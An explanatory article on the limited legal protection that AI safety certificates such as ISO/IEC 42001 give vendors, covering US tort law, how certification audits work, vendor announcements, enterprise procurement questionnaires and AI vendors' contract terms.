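# Whether AI safety certificates shield vendors from liability, and how they are used in enterprise sales

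## What a safety label attests and which liability it might affect

A safety label is any certificate, audit report, seal or official mark that a vendor shows as evidence that its AI product is safe or well governed. Vendors use labels to win business customers, and some hope they will also help in court if the product hurts someone. A label can be effective in sales but offer little legal protection. Its legal weight depends on what was checked, who is suing, and under which rule.

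Suppose a company sells software that steers forklifts in warehouses. Its sales file includes a certificate from an outside auditor, and a logistics firm buys the system partly because of it. Eight months later, a forklift fails to brake and crushes a worker's foot. The worker sues the software company, the logistics firm seeks compensation for having to close the warehouse for a week, and a regulator starts asking about the safety claims in the brochure. The software company's lawyer cites the certificate in its defense.

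### Who stands behind a label

Several organizations contributed to that certificate. A standard writer published the requirements. The best-known standard writer is ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, which issues no certificates, so a company that calls itself "certified by ISO" is mistaken. The certifier audited or tested against the standard and gave written assurance that the vendor meets it. An accreditor may also have confirmed that the certifier is competent. Accreditation is voluntary, and ISO cautions that a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable. Buyers can look up accredited certificates in a public database, IAF CertSearch.

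Specialists call the vendor the first party, the buyer the second and the certifier the third. The certifier has no interest in the sale, but it does have a financial interest in the assessment, according to slides from NIST, the US government's standards and measurement institute. The injured worker and the regulator are not part of this arrangement. Neither chose the standard or the certifier, and the worker has probably never seen the certificate.

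### What a label can cover

Many labels describe an organization and provide little information about its products. A management-system certificate, such as one under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, confirms that a company runs its processes in a required way. The forklift company's auditor may have confirmed that managers keep a list of risks and review accidents without observing how a forklift brakes. An attestation report, such as a SOC 2 report on security, is an accountant's opinion on a company's description of its own controls, and it doesn't cover how the product behaves either.

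Other labels rest on measurements of the product, and what they show depends on what the standard requires. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), gives the example of a coffee pot. If the standard covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element, passing the test does not show that the pot is electrically safe. The primer also distinguishes a performance standard (a water pipe must withstand a given pressure) from a design standard (the pipe must be copper of a given gauge). For the forklift software, a performance standard might set a maximum stopping distance on a wet floor. Test results also go out of date. The primer describes surveillance, or repeated checks after certification, as the way to keep a certificate valid. A vendor that updates its model every few weeks needs those checks more than a coffee pot maker does.

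Finally, a vendor can declare that its own product conforms. According to StandardsPortal, a website on standards practice, a manufacturer may test, inspect and declare conformity, but only a third party may certify it. StandardsPortal's *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* states that the vendor's own tests typically support such a declaration. Those tests may be excellent, but the buyer has only the vendor's word for them.

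### The claims a vendor may face

The Congressional Research Service (2014), which advises the US Congress, lists strict liability, negligence, breach of warranty and misrepresentation among the claims for injuries caused by products. A business customer can also sue over other breaches of its contract, and government agencies can seek penalties. A safety label is relevant to each of these in a different way.

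Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care that causes harm. Under the Massachusetts model jury instruction, *General Negligence*, jurors ask what an ordinarily prudent company would have done in the circumstances, expect greater precautions as the risk grows, and consider whether the defendant knew of the risk. A label helps the vendor most against a negligence claim, since paying for an outside audit is itself a precaution. But if the auditor wrote that the braking needed work and the vendor shipped anyway, the audit report becomes the worker's best evidence that the vendor knew of the risk.

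The usual source for strict product liability is § 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the Restatements as summaries of American case law, and many courts adopt them. Under § 402A, a seller is liable for a product whose defect makes it unreasonably dangerous, even if the seller took all possible care and even if the victim bought nothing from the seller. The defect may be in the product's manufacture, design or warnings. But the section covers only physical harm to people or property, so it doesn't apply to software that merely loses a customer money. How well AI fits into product liability is also unsettled. In a comment collected for NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), a chapter of a report by the US telecommunications agency, the group Open MIC said that legal experts are divided on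 how AI harms fit into this and other existing liability regimes.

A claim for breach of contract belongs to the buyer, here the logistics firm. The forklift vendor may have warranted that the system would perform to a stated level, or promised to keep its certificate current. If it made the second promise, letting the certificate lapse is a breach even if nobody gets hurt. The contract can also cap the vendor's liability to the buyer, or include an indemnity that makes one side bear the other's losses. The worker is not a party to the contract, so the cap ordinarily doesn't limit the worker's claim against the vendor.

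Misrepresentation is a false statement that harms someone who relies on it, and here the label itself may create liability. If a vendor's certificate covers only its management processes but the vendor tells buyers that its forklifts are "certified safe", the logistics firm has grounds to sue. The worker would struggle to make the same claim because they did not rely on any statement.

Regulators can penalize a company even if no one was injured, and a private certifier cannot waive those penalties. In a joint statement that NTIA quoted in 2024, four federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), took the position that their existing powers apply to automated systems. By then the FTC had acted against companies for deceptive advertising about algorithms, including the sellers of a phone app that they claimed could detect melanoma from photographs of moles. In cases about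 unlawfully obtained data, it had also secured the destruction of algorithms built with that data.

### Degrees of protection

NTIA also recorded a warning from The Future Society, a policy group, about "liability-washing", in which companies commission outside audits to escape liability. Depending on the law, a safety label could protect a company from liability completely, partly or not at all.

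| Degree of protection | What happens to the worker's suit |
|---|---|
| No suit allowed | The judge dismisses the claim without asking whether the product was safe. |
| Affirmative defense | The vendor wins if it proves that it met the stated conditions, even if the worker proves everything else. |
| Rebuttable presumption | The court takes the vendor's care, or the product's safety, as given unless the worker proves the contrary. |
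| Capped damages | The worker can win but collects no more than a fixed amount. |
| Evidence of care | The jury hears about the label and decides what it is worth. |
| No effect | The judge keeps the label from the jury, or it has no bearing on the claim. |

A bar on suits can come from a statute that grants immunity or from preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including the right to sue under it. Lawyers use "safe harbor" loosely for any rule that protects those who meet stated conditions, so a vendor can't tell from the phrase alone which row of the table applies. Once a vendor has shown compliance, a complete affirmative defense ends the case, but under a presumption the worker can still win by proving, say, that any sensible engineer would have added a second brake sensor. A model product liability act that the California Supreme Court cited in 1993 creates a presumption: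 warnings that comply with official standards are considered adequate unless the claimant shows that a reasonably prudent seller would have done more.

The ranking of capped damages is debatable, because a vendor facing a very large claim may value a low cap more than a presumption that a good expert witness can overturn. A certifier cannot confer any of the four strongest protections just by issuing a certificate. A rule of law must attach the protection to the label, although a cap can also come from a contract, which binds only those who signed it. Without such a rule, the label is evidence at most. California's SB 813, a measure on outside checks of AI, started with immunity but also ended up treating the label as evidence at most.

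The outcome in the bottom row can occur. *Sullivan v. Werner Company* (Mundy, 2023), the lead opinion of a divided Pennsylvania Supreme Court, describes a man who was injured when the platform of a mobile scaffold gave way and he fell through. He argued that users could accidentally turn the pins that held the platform in place. The manufacturer's expert planned to testify that the design met the rules of OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, and the standards of ANSI, the American National Standards Institute, but the trial judge excluded all of this evidence. During deliberations, the jurors asked whether OSHA inspects every product on the market, and the judge told them not to consider OSHA. When they asked to examine a scaffold, defense counsel covered its certification stickers with exhibit stickers. The jury awarded $2.5 million.

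The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion. Mundy reasoned that compliance evidence shows how the manufacturer behaved and what a standards body would think, whereas the claim concerned the characteristics of the scaffold. Sullivan had dropped his negligence claim during the trial, so the maker's care was irrelevant to the only remaining claim. Only two other justices joined the opinion; a fourth concurred separately and two dissented. *Pennsylvania Stays in a Minority of Two States*, a commentary by the law firm Faegre Drinker, identifies only one other state that takes this position, so the ruling is a poor guide to what courts elsewhere would do. Its distinction between compliance and the attributes that make a product compliant is still useful anywhere. Mundy presumed that evidence of those attributes remains admissible under the ordinary rules. Even in Pennsylvania, then, the forklift vendor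 could probably offer its measured stopping distances as evidence, but not the sticker.

### The default American rule

In most states, a court will usually let the jury hear that the vendor met a standard or followed the custom of its trade, but the jury may still find the vendor liable.

The classic authority on custom is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeal decided by Judge Learned Hand and two colleagues. In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale sank one barge from each tow off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast that morning, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. Neither tug heard the evening forecast, which was worse, because the only radio receivers were the masters' own and did not work. Only one towing line supplied its tugs with receivers,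 although a reliable set cost little.

The tug owner could therefore say that it had done what nearly everyone did. Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually the same as common prudence, but he wrote that an entire trade may be slow to adopt a new device and cannot set its own test. "Courts must in the end say what is required," he wrote. He also noted that there was no settled custom about receivers, so he did not need the passage to decide the case. Later judges adopted it anyway, and the case-law database Go Syfert lists 381 citation events across 89 courts. These include a 2023 ruling from Wisconsin that repeats the point for formal industry standards, which do not settle negligence either. A private AI certificate falls most naturally under this rule.

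In the same case, the barge owner's contracts excused it if it had used "reasonable means" to make the barges seaworthy. The owner argued that it had been diligent, but the court found that its examinations of the pumps had been perfunctory and rejected the defense.

When a legislature or agency wrote the standard, courts reach the same result for a slightly different reason. In *Ramirez v. Plough, Inc.*, Justice Kennard (1993) quotes the official comment on § 288C of the Restatement (Second), which explains that a legal standard is normally a minimum written for ordinary situations, and that a reasonable person may have to do more when the situation calls for it. *Myrick v. Mastagni*, a California case, concerned a 2003 earthquake that brought down part of an unreinforced building and killed a worker. The owner pointed out that the local ordinance gave her until 2018 to strengthen the building,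 but the jury found her negligent and awarded $1.2 million (Quimbee, *Myrick v. Mastagni*). On her appeal, the court restated the rule that a minimum standard does not prevent a finding that a reasonable person would have taken additional precautions.

Violating a safety statute hurts a defendant far more than complying with one helps. Under § 14 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement (3d) on Torts* (2010), an unexcused violation is negligence in itself if the statute is meant to prevent that type of accident and protect that class of victim. Under § 4 of the institute's separate restatement on product liability, a product that violates an applicable safety statute or regulation is defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses, while compliance is a factor to consider but "does not preclude as a matter of law a finding of product defect". A rule on battery fires is therefore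 irrelevant to whether a product's brakes are defective. Section 4 covers only statutes and regulations, so a vendor with a private certificate cannot directly invoke even this limited protection.

Defendants do sometimes win on compliance alone, as the manufacturer did in *Ramirez* itself. A baby had developed Reye's syndrome, which causes severe brain damage, after his mother gave him aspirin. She read only Spanish, and the printed warning was in English. The court held that the manufacturer had no duty to add a Spanish warning. Federal rules prescribed the label in detail, including the wording of some warnings, and Kennard thought legislatures and agencies were better placed than courts to decide which languages to require. Complying with a private standard has occasionally been enough too. Primerus (2017), a law-firm magazine, cites a 2015 federal ruling from Virginia in which the defendant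 won without a trial because it had complied with an ANSI standard.

Under § 4, a judge might properly go that far for an official standard if it is recent, addresses the specific design or warning in dispute, and came out of a full, fair and expert process. Section 4 also gives compliance little or no weight if somebody gave false information to the agency that set the standard or approved the product, or withheld information the agency needed.

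## What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate verifies

Since a private certificate is at most evidence of care, its value in court depends on what the certifier examined. An ISO/IEC 42001 certifier examines how a company manages its AI, but does not test whether any model is accurate, fair or hard to attack.

### What the standard requires

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the standard in December 2023. Organizations of any size that provide or use products containing AI can adopt it. ISO/IEC (2023) defines a management system as the connected parts of an organization through which it sets policies and objectives, together with the processes for achieving them.

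The standard's requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. The forklift software company would first decide which products and parts of the business its system covers (clause 4). Its top managers would adopt an AI policy and assign responsibilities (5). Staff would then assess the risks, including the effects on people such as warehouse workers, decide how to treat those risks, and set objectives (6). The company would train people and keep records (7), carry out the planned assessments and controls (8), monitor the results and audit itself (9), and correct whatever went wrong (10). The standard gives no specific guidance on management processes, so the company can choose its own method for each step.

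An annex adds 38 controls under nine objectives, as Mohandas explains in a post for the group Women in CyberSecurity. A company need not adopt them all, but it must write a statement of applicability that lists the controls and justifies including or omitting each one. If the forklift company buys its vision model from a supplier, it might cite that as its reason for omitting some controls on model development. Two certified vendors can therefore run quite different sets of controls, and a buyer can see the difference only by reading both statements.

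The company must also define its role, because a firm that builds a model has different duties from one that resells or uses it. Manimbo and Sigman, who work for the certifier Schellman, explain in *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (2026) that the certified scope includes that role, the function the AI supports, and the names of the AI systems.

For example, A-LIGN (2025), another certifier, confirms in a certificate issued to the software maker Automation Anywhere that the company has a management system in line with the standard. The certificate's scope covers all the AI-based automation products that the company delivers to customers, including its AI agents, its own models, and models it accesses through Microsoft, Google and Amazon services. A-LIGN certified the management system, and the products are listed only to define where that system applies, though a hurried reader could mistake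 the scope for a list of certified products.

### How an audit works

Certifiers follow two standards. ISO/IEC 17021-1, from 2015, governs audits of every kind of management system. ISO/IEC 42006, issued in July (ISO/IEC, 2025), adds rules for AI. NABCB, India's accreditation board for certifiers, reproduces both sets of rules in a checklist, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026).

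The AI rules require each auditor to have at least four years of practical work in information technology or data protection, at least one year related to AI, 24 hours of training, and earlier auditing experience. The certifier may not outsource the audit, advise the client on managing AI, or run the client's internal audits. Because experienced AI auditors are still scarce, for up to two years after the year the rules were published, someone can qualify to lead an AI audit with three information-security audits instead of three AI audits.

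In stage 1, the audit team reads the company's AI policy, risk assessment and other required documents, and judges whether the company is ready for the main audit. Before the audit, the certifier asks whether the company will withhold anything confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. The audit goes ahead if the certifier decides it can still audit adequately, so a company can earn a certificate without showing the auditors its code.

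In stage 2, the main audit, the team checks that the system works in practice and that the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. Auditors interview staff, watch them work and read records, usually on site, although the certifier can approve remote work after analyzing the risks. They check samples, so if the forklift company's procedure requires a safety engineer to approve every release, an auditor might pull ten of sixty releases and look for the approvals. The audit report must include a disclaimer about sampling, and the team must tell the client at the closing meeting that sampling introduces uncertainty.

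When auditors find that the company has not met a requirement, they record a nonconformity with the evidence for it. They must not suggest the cause or the remedy, since that would be consulting. For a major nonconformity, the certifier must verify the correction before it grants the certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the end of stage 2, it has to repeat that stage. For a minor one, it only needs to accept the company's plan to correct it, so a company can receive a certificate while known problems are still uncorrected. Someone other than the auditors makes the final decision on certification.

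**Surveillance and renewal.** A certificate normally lasts three years. The certifier does a surveillance audit at least once every calendar year, except in years with a renewal audit, and the first must take place within 12 months of the original certification decision. Surveillance audits need not cover the whole management system, but they always cover complaints, changes, earlier nonconformities and the vendor's use of the certifier's mark. The certifier does a fuller audit before renewing the certificate. It must suspend the certificate if the vendor persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses an audit.

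Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced in November 2024 that it had become the first major cloud provider with an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which covered four AI services. It passed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. AWS was first certified before ISO and the IEC published their rules for AI auditors.

Between visits, the vendor must tell the certifier about matters that could affect its management system. NABCB's checklist lists changes in ownership, key staff, sites, scope and major processes as examples. It does not list new model versions, and a vendor could reasonably treat a new version as routine if its release procedure stayed the same.

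### What the auditor does not measure

The audit has no pass mark for accuracy, bias or resistance to attack. The standard defines AI objectives as set by the organization, and "effectiveness" as the extent to which the organization achieves what it planned. If one company aims for its forklifts to stop within three metres and another within six, both could meet their targets and earn the same certificate.

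Auditors check more than paperwork. ISO/IEC defines performance to include the results of using AI systems, and the 2025 rules require auditors to determine whether the company achieved the objectives of its management system. If one of those objectives is a stopping distance, the auditor should ask for proof that the company met it. But the company chooses the target, and the proof will usually be its own test results.

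The audit considers whether the vendor's management system can help it meet its legal obligations, but the auditor does not rule on whether the vendor obeys the law. A note in ISO/IEC 17021-1 states that the audit is not a legal compliance audit.

ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent for personal injury, property damage and financial loss, with the amount of cover in proportion to their clients' turnover. The accompanying note states, "This is not product liability." The cover is only for damage arising from breaches of organizational duties under ISO/IEC 42001.

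### What a vendor may claim

The rules on advertising certification exist largely to keep people from mistaking a certified management system for a safe product. ISO does not issue certificates, and it bars companies from using its logo in connection with certification. A vendor that wants to display a logo has to ask its certifier for one, and ISO/IEC 17021-1 restricts how the vendor may use it.

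The mark must leave no doubt about what the certifier certified. It may not appear on a product or its packaging, or in any other way that could suggest the product conforms to a standard. IAS's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 Section 8* (2016), a set of slides from an accreditation body, repeats this prohibition and the contract terms that support it. Certifiers must require clients by contract to avoid misleading statements, to change their advertising if the scope shrinks, and to withdraw it if they lose the certificate. Clients also may not imply that the certifier has certified a product or service.

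A vendor may mention its certified management system on packaging if it names the standard and the certifier and does not imply that the product is certified. Bureau Veritas, a certifier, tells clients that they may show the mark on a web page about a product made at a certified site, but may have to add a statement about the product. For AI management systems, ISO/IEC 42006 also requires the certificate to state which version of the statement of applicability it is based on, and that it does not authorize the labelling of products, processes or services.

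That last notice could matter in a lawsuit. If the forklift company advertised its trucks as "ISO 42001 certified for safety", the logistics firm could use the certificate to show that the company should have known the claim was wrong. The forklift company could reply that the logistics firm had the same certificate on file and so had no good reason to believe the advertisement.

The certifier is mainly responsible for enforcement. It can demand a correction, suspend or withdraw the certificate, publicize the violation or sue, but it would be acting against a paying client. ISO advises buyers who see a misleading claim to complain to the certifier first. It offers to help the parties talk but does not guarantee a resolution.

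### Oracle's certification and its announcement

In March 2026 two Oracle employees announced the company's certification on its website. A later post by Oracle lists five certified management systems and the services that each one supports:

- AI services on Oracle's cloud, including Generative AI, Language, Speech and Vision
- Oracle Health services
- Life sciences services, including software for clinical trials
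- Fusion business applications
- NetSuite, a separate family of business software

This list is Oracle's own description. Customers can get the certificates from the auditor or ask their Oracle account team for them. The list appeared about two months after the announcement, so it may include systems that Schellman certified in between. The table compares the main claims in *Advancing Responsible AI for Enterprise Customers (Oracle ISO/IEC 42001 Certification)* (Menhinick and Faini, 2026) with what the certification can support.

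| What Oracle announced | What the certification supports |
|---|---|
| Oracle has certification for its "AI services portfolio". | Schellman certified management systems, each tied to named services. A buyer has to check that a given service is on the list. |
| Products operate under "clearly defined policies, objectives, and controls". | This is a fair description for services in scope, subject to the limits of sampling. |
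| The standard promotes nine principles. Under fairness, "decisions remain unbiased", and under reliability, performance is consistent. | Oracle must assess and manage such risks. The certificate shows no measured level of bias or reliability. |
| Certification strengthens Oracle's readiness for laws such as the EU AI Act. | The preparation may help, but the auditor did not carry out a legal compliance audit. |
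| Customers who use "Oracle's certified AI services" inherit key elements of the management system. | Customers may benefit from Oracle's procedures. The services are not certified, and neither are the customers. |
| Schellman, which issued the certificate, holds accreditation from the ANSI National Accreditation Board. | A buyer can verify this with the certifier or the accreditor. |

Most of the announcement is defensible when read carefully. Menhinick and Faini describe the nine principles as the basis of the standard, not as test results for Oracle's products. They also concede that the outputs of AI systems "can't always be guaranteed in advance", which is more candid than most sales material. Still, a hospital manager who reads "decisions remain unbiased" under a headline about certification could easily conclude that someone had measured the bias.

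The phrase "certified AI services" is harder to defend because of the rule against implying that a certifier has certified a service. It may just be loose shorthand, since the rest of the post discusses management systems at length. Oracle's later post is more careful, describing the certification as independent validation that the company has institutionalized AI governance, with clear ownership, risk management and operational controls. But it specifies Oracle's role, as AI provider and producer, for only one of the five systems.

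AWS better explains whether customers inherit its certification. It tells them that they are not "automatically certified by association", although its own certificate may make it easier for them to get one. The standard also covers companies that only use AI, so a hospital that uses Oracle's software to sort patient messages would need to assess the risks of that use itself, because Oracle's auditor could not have done so for it.

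### How many certificates exist

No official count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is available. The usual source for such figures is ISO's annual survey, which covers certificates from accredited certifiers. But the 2024 edition, as summarized in GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), covers 16 standards and omits ISO/IEC 42001. It lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard to which many AI vendors are already certified, and 110 for the similarly numbered ISO 44001, which concerns business partnerships.

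The total has probably grown during 2026. Manimbo and Sigman reported in February that interest in certification had surged over the previous year, but they gave no figure. One company can hold several certificates, so the number of certificates may exceed the number of certified vendors.

### The case for certifying a process

AI products change too quickly for a test result to stay current for long. ISO/IEC notes in the standard's introduction that systems that keep learning change their behavior while in use. A vendor that updates its model every week will release about fifty versions between surveillance audits. A buyer can learn little about the fiftieth version from a laboratory test of the first, but a good release procedure applies to all of them if staff follow it. A process audit can also cover dozens of services at once, as Oracle's list shows.

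Vendors and certifiers market these certificates as more than statements about procedure. BSI, a certifier, promises "tender readiness" and independently verified evidence of responsible AI practices in its 2026 brochure *Establishing Clear AI Governance and Accountability*. BSI also warns that the standard does not guarantee compliance with any single regulation. Manimbo and Sigman write that companies that treat governance as a signal of trust see faster customer adoption and less friction in sales. They also mention a potential safe harbor under a Colorado AI law that the state has since repealed.

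Some consultants also promise speed. E Com Security Solutions advertises that every client it has guided to ISO/IEC 42001 certification passed at the first attempt, and that the whole service typically takes no more than two weeks. A company that already ran a mature AI management system might meet that schedule, but one that started from nothing would have very few records for an auditor to sample, so its certificate would mostly show that it had written the right documents.

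These materials show how sellers present the certificate, not how buyers understand it. An experienced procurement team may know what a management-system certificate covers, but sellers have little incentive to correct a buyer who assumes it covers more. ISO/IEC 42006 requires a notice on the certificate, which suggests that the standard's drafters expected this mistake.

The speed of change is a good reason to audit the process, but it does not justify withholding the results. If the forklift company's process works, it produces measured stopping distances for each release, and the company can give those to the buyer with the certificate. Manimbo and Sigman themselves describe AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents, as more technical because it combines governance requirements with testing.

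## How labels work in an enterprise purchase

Suppose the logistics firm from the forklift example wants a second AI product, a $200,000-a-year agent that answers shippers' questions and rebooks late deliveries. The vendor has a SOC 2 report and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate covers how the vendor manages AI, not how well the agent works. These documents can save both companies weeks of work before the firm signs, but they may have little legal effect afterward unless the contract incorporates them.

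### From the trust page to the questionnaire

The firm's security manager would probably start at the vendor's trust page. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a Trust & Compliance Center that offers certifications, audit reports and other documents to customers' security, legal and procurement teams. At this stage a label replaces a round of emails, and a vendor without one may not make the shortlist.

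A customer may know that a vendor has been audited without having read the audit reports. Under its services agreement of May 2025, OpenAI must send its latest audit reports to a customer that asks in writing, at most once a year, and the customer must keep them confidential.

The firm might then issue a request for proposals (RFP), which lists its requirements and invites bids. The analyst company HFS Research urged buyers to make ISO/IEC 42001 certification mandatory for AI vendors in *ISO 42001 is the silver bullet for your AI compliance nightmares* (2024). It is unclear how many have done so. Despite its title, Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement* (2026) found no verified adoption rate and left open whether the certificate would become a default RFP requirement or stay a preference. It did so even though Bright Defense sells compliance services and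 gains if buyers insist on certificates.

The security questionnaire comes next. Most companies keep theirs private, but American universities share a public one, the Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT). The University of Massachusetts requires a completed HECVAT from every supplier whose product contains AI or machine learning, and asks for it when starting a purchase request, a contract negotiation or a request for proposals.

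The current version has 321 questions, 32 of them about AI, according to SaltyCloud's *HECVAT 4.0* (2025), a guide from a company that sells software for processing such forms. The AI questions open only if the vendor uses AI features or plans to add them within 12 months. Among other things, the vendor must disclose:

- whether the AI features can be switched off quickly
- whether it uses customers' queries and uploads to tune its models
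- whether sensitive data can be traced and removed from training sets
- whether a person reviews sensitive or high-impact actions

A vendor that answers "no" has to explain what it does instead. For the rebooking agent, the last of the four questions is probably the most useful, and the firm could not answer it from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. But the vendor fills in the form itself, so the firm has an outside check of the vendor's general procedures and only the vendor's word about the product.

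Some buyers accept a label in place of a completed form. EDUCAUSE, the university technology association that publishes the HECVAT form, tells vendors in its *HECVAT FAQs for Corporations* that most colleges will accept a recent SOC 2 Type 2 report, in which an auditor tests controls over a period of months. It says sales literature is not a substitute. A SOC 2 report on security isn't designed to answer the form's 32 questions about AI, so a college that accepts the report in place of the whole form saves time but doesn't get those answers.

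Vendors can also publish a completed questionnaire alongside the certificate. Om_Vaiti (2025), a Microsoft employee, announced that Microsoft 365 had done this through a program run by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body with a public registry. This is more useful to a buyer than the certificate alone, because anyone can read the answers without asking for them.

### The risk review at Microsoft

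Microsoft also buys AI, and its rules for suppliers show which step a certificate can replace. Under its *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2026), each supplier in the program has a status of Green or Red, and Microsoft's purchasing tools check for Green before a deal can go ahead. New suppliers cannot start work until they have completed the compliance process, according to the program's web page, *SSPA*.

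An AI supplier first attests that it meets Microsoft's data protection requirements, including Section K, which covers AI. It then needs independent assurance on Section K, so it either pays an assessor to check its compliance or submits an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Microsoft accepts the certificate because it considers the standard a close match for its own requirements.

So the certificate lets the supplier skip one assessment. The supplier must still complete the yearly self-attestation within 90 days, with no extensions, and meet any other requirements that apply. A supplier of online software may also need an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security. Microsoft can still demand an independent assessment if it has a specific reason, such as a recent data incident.

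An assessor's letter must be unqualified, so the supplier has to fix every failure before submitting it. A supplier that submits an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate instead may still have minor problems to correct.

Neither route requires an outsider to attack the AI system. Until March 2026, Section K required suppliers to do red teaming before deployment, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Microsoft then removed that requirement, as Schellman's *Microsoft DPR v12* (2026) reports, and dropped a duty to identify demographic groups that the system might serve badly. Schellman lists red teaming as removed and does not say that another requirement absorbed it. The company, which sells these assessments as well as ISO certification, describes the revision as mostly consolidation. That may be true of the other changes.

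Reviewers also have to check that a certificate covers the product on sale. Microsoft warns suppliers not to send an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for a data center when the contract is for a software service. For AI, it asks only for ISO 42001 certification, but reviewers need to check what that covers too. *ISO 42001 and Its Impact on Customer Trust*, by the accounting firm BDO, explains that certified companies choose which AI services to include. Some begin with a core set and add the rest later.

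Timing is another weakness. Microsoft runs its program on an annual cycle, while *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that buyers refresh the due-diligence file, including certifications, whenever the model version changes. A vendor that changes models every month would require twelve reviews a year, which few procurement teams are likely to carry out for a $200,000 service.

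### How far buyers rely on labels

No independent study appears to have measured how many buyers read the reports behind the labels. The best evidence is a July 2021 mailing list discussion among a few university security staff, who had nothing to sell, about what to do when a vendor refuses to fill in the HECVAT.

Weissbohn (2021), the security director at Governors State University, wrote that a vendor with a clean SOC 2 Type 2 report would not have to complete the form, because the report took precedence. If the report lacked something the university needed, his team would talk to the vendor. Townsend (2021), the interim chief information officer at Wheaton College in Illinois, also accepted the report in place of the form, provided it showed no significant shortcomings. Both conditions imply that someone opened the report, but that person may have checked only the auditor's overall opinion,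 which takes minutes, and not studied the list of failed controls, which takes longer.

Feldman, a security manager at Montgomery College, was more guarded. Even after an assessment, her team generally asked for data protection language in the contract. One vendor had also sent her a PDF of a HECVAT it had scored itself. She wanted to do her own scoring, but the vendor refused to give her the original spreadsheet.

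The three emails suggest that some buyers treat an audit report as a substitute for asking their own questions. They are too few to show how common this is, and they concern security reports from before the current wave of AI products.

The evidence that ISO/IEC 42001 helps to close sales is weaker. HFS Research called the certificate a "door opener" that speeds up sales, but it gave no sales figures, and its only example was a certified software company, ORO Labs, whose chief marketing officer it quoted. Bright Defense warns that vendors without the certificate may face longer questionnaires and slower sales, and BDO, which also sells attestation services, presents it as an effective way to meet customers' expectations. These claims are plausible, and the certificate does remove a step in Microsoft's program, but it is unknown how typical Microsoft is. SaltyCloud reports that 63% of higher-education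 institutions have no formal process for managing the risks of outside suppliers. Buyers at those institutions could give a logo on a trust page more weight than it deserves, because nobody has the job of checking what the logo stands for.

### What remains of the label in the contract

A warranty is a promise in the contract that a stated fact is true or will remain true. If the fact proves false, the buyer has a claim. A Business Law Today article (2024) on a model addendum for AI purchases therefore advises buyers to get warranties on the system's functionality, performance, accuracy and legal compliance. A certificate on a website is only marketing material unless the contract refers to it.

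The standard business terms of two large AI vendors offer much less than the model addendum. The table's left column comes from Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and the right column from OpenAI's May 2025 agreement.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's warranty | It has authority to sign, and doing so breaks none of its corporate rules | The services match their documentation in all material respects |
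| Everything else | "As is" | "As is" |
| Liability cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Amount paid in the 12 months before the event |
| Outside the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence, willful misconduct and the customer's unpaid bills |
| Disputes | Arbitration | Arbitration |

OpenAI has since updated its agreement. The January 1, 2026 version keeps the 12-month cap, according to the machine-written summary in *OpenAI Business Terms* on ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms.

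Three kinds of clause limit what a buyer can do with a certificate it saw before signing. The first is the entire-agreement clause. Under OpenAI's version, the written agreement replaces all earlier communications and understandings, which would include a salesperson's email with the certificate attached. Any conditions the customer adds to a purchase order have no effect. Anthropic's version lists documents that are part of the agreement, including its usage policy, data processing addendum and pricing page, but it does not list the trust page.

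Anthropic also disclaims any warranty that its services or outputs are accurate, complete or free of errors. A buyer who took its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as a sign of accuracy has therefore agreed in writing that Anthropic did not promise accuracy.

Finally, the cap limits how much the buyer can recover. Anthropic's cap covers breach of contract, negligence and strict product liability, so the buyer can't avoid it by suing on different legal grounds. Both vendors also exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. OpenAI makes an exception to this exclusion if it fails to follow its own published security measures, but its total liability is still capped unless the failure amounts to gross negligence or willful misconduct.

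OpenAI's agreement states that an independent auditor has evaluated the company's security policies and controls, so a customer could cite the contract if that were untrue. But OpenAI does not promise any particular result or commit to keeping a named certificate, and its beta services have not gone through the same auditing.

A buyer might try to rely on OpenAI's warranty that its services match their documentation, because the agreement defines documentation broadly enough to include material that OpenAI makes public. That could help if OpenAI had published a specific claim about how a service performs. A management-system certificate contains no such claim, so it gives the buyer little basis for arguing that the service fails to match its documentation.

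The better solution is to put the label in the order form, which lists what the customer is buying. In OpenAI's agreement, the order form prevails over every other part. The logistics firm could ask its vendor to state there that it holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covering the rebooking agent, will keep it for the whole term and will report any suspension within five days. Whether the vendor agrees depends on how much it wants the sale.

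Both vendors require arbitration, so a private arbitrator would usually decide how much the label counts in a dispute with the buyer. The rule that juries may consider evidence of compliance matters mainly when someone outside the contract sues.

### How common these terms are

Data on AI contracts are limited. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* argues that AI vendors often allocate risk in their own favor. Figures from TermScout, a commercial contract analysis company, are consistent with this. According to the reference website State of AI, TermScout compared AI vendors' contracts with those for online software in general and found that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability, compared with 81% of online software vendors. The gap was wider for promises that the product will match its documentation, which 17% of AI vendors made, compared with 42% of online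 software vendors.

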